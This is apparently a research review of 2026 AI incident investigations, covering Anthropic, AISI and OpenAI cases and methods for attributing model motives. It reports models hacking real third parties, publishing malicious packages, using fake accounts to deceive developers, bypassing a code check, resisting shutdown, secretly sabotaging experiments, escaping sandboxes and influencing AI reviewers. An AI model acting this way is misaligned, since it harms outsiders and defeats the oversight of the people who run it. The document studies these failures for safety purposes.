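Model forensics turns these steps into a general method. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the warning-shot post, applies it to six test environments. Investigators first read the chain of thought, which is a good source of hypotheses, though not always faithful. For each hypothesis, they predict how the model's behaviour would change if they altered the prompt or the files it sees. They then make the change, rerun the model many times and compare how often the action occurs, using the rate before the change as P1 and the rate after it as P0. Since nobody knows the true reason for the action, the standard of proof is agreement between independent tests.

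*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which surveys earlier work on investigating AI incidents, lists the randomness of models as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what a model did. Rerunning the model in the same circumstances shows how often it behaves that way, much as a set of climate simulations shows how often a heatwave occurs, but it does not remove that limit.

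The difficult part is making an edit that changes only one thing. Aditya and Gerson, who did earlier case studies under Rajamanoharan and Nanda, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding a warning to the email. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, and to about 3% only when they removed several other factors as well. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only once the stronger factors were gone, so testing one factor at a time would have missed the country's effect.

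The model's own explanations were a poor guide to its behaviour. It endorsed many reasons at once, and although ethical reasons had the largest effect, it cited others more often.

A test can also miss a real cause if it is clumsily worded. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into models' chains of thought to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt, and found little effect. The models often ignored these sentences or quickly overrode them. When the researchers instead let the model generate sentences with the same meaning at the same point, some of these eliminated the blackmail.

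### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The warning-shot post works through one case from start to finish. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check to a code library and then save its work. The library already contained a great many errors of the kind the check detects, so the check blocked the save. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which the instructions did not allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

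The model's chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's. This suggested laziness, meaning a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. If laziness was the cause, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and the rate of workarounds did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. The rival explanation was that the model mistakenly believed it was not supposed to fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes have given the same advice when asked what someone else should do in this situation, but it never did.

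So the shortcut was probably deliberate. To test whether the model also knew that the user would disapprove, the researchers gave it a chance to cover up by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the workaround that a broad one would catch. If the model knew it had done wrong, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, but the researchers never saw this.

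The researchers rightly call the result an absence of evidence, because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or known that it was cheating and still been unwilling to hide it. If a model that knew it was cheating would give itself away in this test only 30% of the time, and one that didn't know never would, then an investigator who initially thought it 50% likely that Kimi knew should lower that estimate only to 41%. For such a test to provide stronger evidence, researchers would first have to show that it catches a model known to hide its tracks.

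Whether the behaviour counts as misalignment also depends on the definition. Kimi's tendency to take shortcuts conflicts with what its users want, so it is misalignment in the broad sense. It is unresolved whether the case meets the strict definition, which requires the model to know that it is going against the user.

### One behaviour, many possible motives

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* sums up the central difficulty as "behavior underdetermines motivation". Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that can produce the same outward behaviour: unclear instructions, role-play, a trained habit of finishing the task, and a real internal goal. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty,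 avoiding harm to others, or showing something like "AI solidarity", and the behaviour fits all three explanations equally well.

Attribution is easier for climate scientists because they know most of the possible causes before a study starts, such as greenhouse gases, El Niño, air pollution and irrigation. For an AI model, the list of possible causes is open-ended, and the right one may be something nobody would consider for a person. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results to replace some that defamed Anthropic, it looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had mistaken the defamatory results for text planted to attack it, which it had been trained to ignore.

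Gupta and colleagues therefore want researchers to say which kind of claim their evidence supports. Careful counting is enough to show what a model does. To show that the behaviour has harmful effects, researchers need to test it across realistic variations, and to show why the model does it, they need interventions that test alternative explanations. Gupta and colleagues think many studies of "deception" or "self-preservation" make claims about why a model does something with only evidence of what it does.

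Waiting for proof can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. They reply to this objection that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as settled. The same trade-off between false alarms and misses divided climate scientists over floods. The warning-shot post argues that false alarms about AI do further harm, because sensational stories with harmless explanations make people less likely to believe a true case later.

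### Do models have motives at all?

Looking for a motive assumes that the model has one. The warning-shot post raises a serious objection to this assumption, most of which it credits to the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey. A model may be "split-brained", with one part driving an action while another represents that action as wrong. Some of what drives its output may also lie outside the helpful assistant character it is playing, and that character may have no access to it. If so, blackmail in one scenario would not show that the model is unethical in general.

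The researchers reply that by a motive they mean any simple factor that helps explain what the model does across various contexts, whatever is happening inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar approach to minds in general, which he called the intentional stance.

This makes motives testable. If Kimi K2 Thinking is lazy in this sense, it should also cut corners on other tedious jobs. Similarly, a model driven purely by ethics should have spoken up at a similar rate in the investor email test whoever the reader was. Kimi K2.5 spoke up in 88% of runs when the reader was the company's board, 23% when it was a regulator and 11% when it was the company's landlords. The rate rose with the amount of money the reader stood to lose, so ethics was at best part of the explanation.

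Because this definition treats a motive as a pattern across contexts, investigators cannot infer one from a single incident. They have to establish the pattern in other contexts and then show that the motive influenced the model's behaviour in this incident. Similarly, a heatwave study estimates the effect of greenhouse gases from physics and many simulations, not from the one hot week.

### Why a harmless cause in one test does not clear the model

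Even if confusion caused the resistance in the maths test, it may not explain resistance in other tasks. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models by inserting shutdown requests into 150 recorded work sessions, using six wordings at each of ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks, but a model's record on one set did not predict its record on another. For example, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on another.

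Some of this was reasonable caution. On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 ignored no requests with the signature check and 23% without it. It was also one of the hardest models to fool, stopping for only 1 of 32 fake requests planted in its files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. But doubt about the source cannot explain everything, because 61% of the failures in the sessions recorded with real developers came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models then wrote that they wanted to finish their work.

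Results for Google's Gemini models vary even more with the setting. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave the models opportunities to misbehave during realistic work on Google's own research code. The models did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged them to act as agents with goals or gave them a hidden goal. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. The model secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. In one run it reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, so it should act subtly, which makes its behaviour hard to explain as a mistake.

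These results are compatible, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and kept adjusting them. Their rates show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also mentioned that it might be in a test. The same team notes that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but other failures still appeared in new ones.

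Tests that find no misbehaviour also have limits. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no sabotage by three Claude models in simulated safety research. They warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that their tests could miss this.

Behaviour that has an innocent explanation in a test can still cause harm outside it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats its surroundings as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation in which nothing has consequences. This may be harmless in a simulation, but a model with the same habit can do damage when it is connected to real computers. Pre-release audits do not reliably catch such habits. Anthropic admitted that its own audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as what it later found behind the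 incidents it disclosed in July 2026.

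## Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious software package: a first verdict reversed

In late July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mostly blamed faults in how the tests were set up. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) blamed the models too. The facts had hardly changed, but Anthropic had at first accepted the models' own account of why they acted, and its researchers had since tested that account.

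### What the model did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden information. They measure a model's abilities before its release, so they run without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Irregular, a security company, had built the exercises. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access. The model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and no prompt limited where it could look.

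Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. The model soon found a connection to the outside world and decided to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, to try to get the company's computers to install it. Getting a PyPI account took up most of the session's 1,881 actions. At one point, the model looked for money to pay for a phone number.

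The model finally published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely scan new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

Early on, the model had considered whether any of this was real. It wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then changed its mind, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

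### Why Anthropic first blamed the set-up

Staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, had found the three incidents by the next day and published their findings on 30 July. They attributed the incidents mainly to the harness (the software that runs a model during a test) and to how the tests were run, and less to the models' alignment.

They argued that the prompt had told the models they were offline, so the models believed that the real systems they found were part of the simulation. The exercise called for attacking simulated systems, so on this account the harm was a good-faith mistake based on false information. Anthropic did criticise the lengths Mythos 5 went to, which it thought would have alerted a human participant that the systems were real.

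This argument is partly right. Such exercises often contain realistic detail, so looking real is weak evidence that a target is real. But the verdict depended on Mythos 5 believing it was in an exercise, and the evidence for that belief was mostly its chain of thought. If it suspected the target was real, the same actions were an attack on strangers.

On 31 August Anthropic named motivated reasoning and recklessness as preliminary findings, but left open how much the models had worked out. In September it withdrew the July verdict and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which meant reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, which meant pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

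### Could the model tell that it was on the real internet?

Researchers at Anthropic took each output that the model had received from the systems it interacted with and showed it, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only three outputs, or 1%. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not commented on the other 27%.

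So the model could recognise the evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to it, though, because the fresh copies were asked directly and saw none of the earlier transcript. Anyone with good reason to expect a simulation should discount a few realistic details.

That excuse eventually stops being reasonable. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven such outputs, it should think there is a 56% chance that it is on the real internet. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven. This calculation is too harsh, because it treats each output as independent evidence, and a good simulation would be realistic throughout. But Mythos 5 could at least have tried to find out where it was, and it never tested its surroundings systematically.

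The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

Twice during the session, the software condensed the older part of the transcript to save space. The model's admissions fell to almost nothing after the first time and jumped to about 40% after the second. A belief that changes this much when the transcript is shortened is not closely based on the evidence.

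The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question described the reply as a private note (27% of the time) than in ordinary replies (13%). When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

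Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of what it believed, but a language model can contradict itself without any plan to deceive. The researchers also found that small changes in a question's wording changed the reply.

### Changing what the model said without changing what it did

Resampling lets researchers look at a model's actions instead of relying on what it says it believes. They went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, edited the preceding output to look more like the real internet, and let the model continue for five turns. The share of replays in which it said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one replay it remarked that the registry looked real, or like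 a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

This result is the strongest evidence against the July verdict. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack rarer.

However, the edits may have weakened the belief less than the jump to 88% suggests. At the end of these replays, the researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they would or might in 17% of replays with the realistic edits, compared with 10% with no edits and 3% with edits that made the internet look fake. The ranges for the 17% and 10% figures overlap. A model can also write that something might be real while thinking it very unlikely, and we would then expect it to carry on much as before.

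The researchers then added one line to the output saying that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading it, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

A model that did not care about real victims would have continued after that line, and an honestly confused one should have hesitated more as its doubts grew. Mythos 5 stopped reliably only when no doubt remained, and a person who treated other people's property that way would be reckless, whatever they said they believed.

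Momentum also seems to have played a part. Near the points where the model did harm, the researchers inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. When one turn of the model's own work followed the message, it stopped in 55%, with two turns in 45% and with three in 40%. Without the message it never stopped. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

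In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The replays make this less certain, because in a session of 1,881 actions, most actions come long after the prompt. But a model may be more likely to follow a rule it reads before it has any plan than one it receives halfway through its work.

The researchers also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated (19%), the tool described the environment as real. The tool sometimes makes things up, so this mismatch is not strong evidence. Elsewhere it described the model as "building a justification for continuing", which may only mean that the model was writing out an argument for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as weak support.

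Mythos 5 was clearly misaligned in the broad sense, since nobody who built or ran it wanted it to behave like this. The strict definition requires knowledge, and the tests are less conclusive about that. The model said early on that its plan might do real harm, so it knew this at the time, but nobody has shown that it still knew when it published the package.

### Two models that went wrong differently

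Claude Opus 4.7 did not believe it was in a simulation. In four runs of one exercise, it failed to find the flag, then found and attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded users' data, and in one run it deleted an account. When the researchers paused that run and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. It usually assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

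The researchers replayed the start of the attack with different additions to the transcript:

| Added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Almost all of the 23% involved only reading pages or data. The detailed percentages suggest 48 replays per row. If so, the true rate behind the observed zero could be as high as about 6%.

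Opus 4.7's behavior therefore depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the target was real. This fault looks easier to correct than Mythos 5's, because an operator can state what is allowed. But the model itself questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It looked best in the July account because it had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack without prompting. Anthropic cited this as one reason for "cautious optimism".

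Replays undermined that first verdict. When restarted from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each later stretch of ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never have stopped. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth. The July account correctly described what the model did, but one transcript can't show whether good behaviour was typical or lucky.

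This model did respond to evidence. When the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, the 5.5% fell to zero, and when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. Unlike Mythos 5, it had also spent a long stretch of the session testing whether the internet was real. It reached the wrong answer, and did so again in 75% of the researchers' replays of that stretch. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to a real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

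When the researchers accused the research model of bias, it agreed at least partly every time. In 28% of its answers, it also changed its conclusion and accepted that the internet was real.

### How much the set-up was to blame

The research model searched for other targets because its own had disappeared. The practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, which left the model with a task it could not finish and no way to report that. In one set of replays, the researchers added a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay started at the point where the model found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it started later, after the model's reasoning had turned to whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

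An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem in a fourth incident, in January 2026. The July search missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation. The model accidentally cut off its own target, understood that the exercise was now impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to end the exercise seven more times during the session. Meanwhile, it broke into a third party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

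This model never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed that whatever it found was part of the exercise, and it raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning. Anthropic has not studied this incident as closely as the others and is less worried about it, largely because the model tried to stop. After discovering the incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

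Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the set-up. The company says it normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but in Opus 4.7's exercise it missed a little-known web domain, which models from more than one of its customers then attacked. Irregular does not think the incident reveals anything notable about any one model, since the site was poorly protected and most leading models could easily break into it.

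That point about ability is fair, but it does not explain why the models treated the site as a permitted target. By Irregular's own account, the models' instructions included the internal addresses of the intended target.

Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Most runs probably never combined an open connection with a task the model could not finish, so the low rate is weak evidence about what a model does when both are present.

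Since then, Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm that every challenge can be solved and to state what is in scope. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". As these incidents show, a model that trusts a false claim may treat anything that contradicts it as fake. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

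### Putting other models in the same position

Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's alignment as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. It had noticed that the model sometimes took reckless actions and seemed aware that they were transgressive. But Anthropic had never tested the model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

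After the incidents, the company built such exercises, with an AI system simulating the internet. The company ran the main exercise 150 times and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. It also used a separate set of ordinary programming tasks to test whether models would try to get out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

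| Model | Did something severely harmful | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. That is true, but they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the security exercise. The assessment also calls Mythos 5 the worst production model in all the replications, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The high figure for Mythos 5 in the first column is hard to dismiss, but the exact ranking of the models is less certain because the AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

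A deeper problem is that the internet in these exercises was simulated. In every run where a model did severe harm, the model had correctly said that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted the infrastructure as real but decided that the people on it were bots or actors. The exercises show how readily a model acts once it has decided that a situation is fake, but not how often it would wrongly decide this on the real internet.

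Replaying the original transcripts partly avoids this problem, because most of what the model sees in them came from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Mythos 5 in about 23%. But at the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined. These replays lasted one turn and placed each newer model in the middle of another model's work.

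### The search for a cause in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. If some tasks reward cheating, a model could learn to find arguments for breaking the rules. In August, Anthropic reported testing this idea by training a model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked both internal and outside systems. In a simplified version of an incident at another company, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, but none of the eight production models ever did. Training of this kind can evidently produce such behaviour, but the test does not show that it produced Mythos 5's.

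The evidence from Mythos 5's own training records was less clear-cut. An AI classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had been rewarding such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by saying its environment was simulated. In one, it decided it could buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox. The website was a mock-up, so nobody lost money. But Anthropic thinks a model that does much of its training in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

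The researchers also scored models for biased reasoning across 12 scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Opus 4.6 was among the most biased models, with a higher average than Mythos 5, yet it did severe harm in the security exercise only about a quarter as often. Biased reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 may also be more reckless, or better at carrying out a harmful plan.

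The best lead was a decision Anthropic made while training Mythos 5. It had trained two versions. Training for one included some early "alignment environments", such as tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, where the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Training for the other left these out and also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. This second version scored slightly worse on alignment, though within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now calls removing the alignment environments a mistake.

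In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and trained it further with a broader set of alignment environments. The saved copy had an average bias score of about 5.2, which fell to 2.8 after the new training. The released Mythos 5, which was also trained from that copy, scored 4.1.

This comes close to changing one suspected cause while holding the rest constant, which is rare in investigations of AI incidents. It falls a little short because the released version's training also penalised unnecessary questions, which might have taught it to continue instead of asking. The researchers had also built the 12 scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to Mythos 5. The score measures how a model argues, and nobody has shown that the new branch would have refused to publish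 the package. The company says it has found no single root cause.

### How far to trust the September verdict

AI systems did much of the grading, labelling the models' reasoning and judging their answers, and staff could not check every label by hand. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in absolute rates. For example, an overly strict grader would inflate the 69% for Opus 4.7, but it would probably inflate the 23% as well.

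A grader that takes what a model writes as true is harder to correct for. The company ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it made the same error as the people who wrote the July verdict. The chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated, so it flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%.

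The replays have their own weaknesses. In the longer ones, a Claude model invented the replies that real systems would have sent. The replays also began partway through a transcript, often after the model had already done something wrong, so some of the bad behaviour may simply continue what came before. The reminder test suggests that this effect is strong. It may make the models look worse than they would from a fresh start, but it doesn't undermine the comparisons between edits, since every replay from a given point starts with the same history.

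Finally, Anthropic was judging its own product. The July verdict was more comfortable for a company that sells these models. The September verdict is easier to believe because it went against the company's interests. Anthropic still chose the tests and which transcripts to release, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check how it interpreted the chain of thought.

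They can also compare the incident with one that did not depend on a misconfigured connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

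## Two other incidents of July 2026: who investigates, and with what access

Anthropic had investigated its own product, but two other incidents that July involved other investigators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, examined a failure in its own testing, and Anthropic studied the same incident separately. OpenAI let outside researchers into its offices for six days after its agents hacked another company. Each group's access limited what it could say about the cause.

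### One challenge, run 122 times

AISI also tests models with capture-the-flag exercises in simulated networks. In July it ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. It left the models connected to the internet to see the most they could do, and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within about an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

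In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target got software from the public code-sharing site GitHub, and chose a project there whose developer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a harmful change to the project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when an outside developer warned about the code, the model called it an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it and tried to put the harmful part back. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

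AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs, and the other six models did so in 1.3% of theirs. If the other models stand in for a world without Mythos 5's dispositions, the probability ratio is about 17 and the FAR is 0.94.

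Those figures are fragile, because one more bad run among the other models would have halved the ratio. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The models also differ in ability as well as disposition, so a model might not misuse fake accounts simply because it can't set one up.

### The causes AISI named in August

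AISI's first account named four contributing causes:

- The model was persistent. It kept looking for a way through, and some of the routes it found involved deceiving people.
- The challenge was hard, and faulty prompts sometimes made it harder by wrongly ruling out the intended solution.
- The internet was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.
- Nobody had told the model not to direct its internet access at outsiders or deceive people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

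The harm required the open connection, but the other models had it too, so it cannot explain why Mythos 5 behaved so differently. Faulty prompts better explain some runs, though AISI says the model also went beyond its task in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The faulty prompts accidentally tested one of the four, the missing prohibition, because they put the network that the model needed off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with such prompts, the model tried to attack that network anyway. This did no damage, because the forbidden network was the intended route. But it suggests that an explicit limit may not hold when the model can see no permitted way to finish.

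Outside experts disagreed about how much AISI was to blame. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the common failure in that summer's incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents with unrestricted network access (Willison). Better monitoring would have stopped the model sooner, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the model tried to deceive a stranger.

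In August, AISI could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional test.

### Telling the model that the developer is real

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up. AISI's full results are in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) and centre on one experiment.

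As in the incident with the harmful package, the testing software had condensed the older part of the transcript into a summary. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, so the model continued from a text that already described its victims as fictional. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person with no link to the test and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the point where it was about to submit the harmful change, 25 times for each number of added statements. A second AI system invented all the replies, so nothing reached the real internet.

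With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued anyway. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs, counting preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. With so few runs, the true rate could be just under 90%, but there is no sign that the additions reduced it.

Anthropic's replays of the package incident had suggested the same conclusion, so the belief that the developer was simulated appears to have a FAR of zero. However, in the 25 runs with all 16 additions, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the developer after every turn, and it answered "simulated" more often as the run went on, although nothing it had seen supported this. The belief may have returned, as deleted ideas did in the blackmail experiments. But a belief that returns as the attack proceeds seems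 more likely to be a result of the attack than its cause.

When the researchers added a section to the summary saying not to attack, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The rate fell from 100% to 12%, which gives the missing prohibition a FAR of 0.88. Of AISI's August causes that anyone has tested this way, it is by far the strongest. The 12% is still worrying. In one of the three runs, the model identified contradictory statements in the summary, then planned how to disguise the harmful code.

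### Whether the model knew

Under the strict definition, whether an incident counts as misalignment depends on what the model knew. Mythos 5's separate answers show that it could work out that its attack would harm a real person, but they don't show that it did so while attacking, because the question itself raised the possibility.

The chains of thought give a partial answer. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model never mentioned such harm. A person who saw the danger and went ahead, as in the first group of runs, would usually be called reckless, and one who could easily have seen it but never considered it, as in the second, would be called careless.

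The gap between the models' answers and actions also depends on the question asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected the models' arguments that the developer was simulated, and judged 15 types of argument clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 21% it noted that the project fit the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching GitHub for that theme. In 12% it relied on the date being 2026, which had also misled it in the incident with the harmful package.

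All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was real and anyone arguing otherwise would have had to use bad arguments. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

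Anthropic's follow-up covered the same incident and eight other runs. XenoSpectrum reports that the model repeatedly guessed at the test computer's password in six of the eight, and tried to influence AI systems that might review its code in five. Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the one with the harmful package, though the model had strayed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings, attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. Anthropic found the same momentum in its own incidents.

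### Why newer models did better

AISI also built 100 simulated security challenges to see how common such attacks are. The first column of results gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the second its main stated reason when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
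| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

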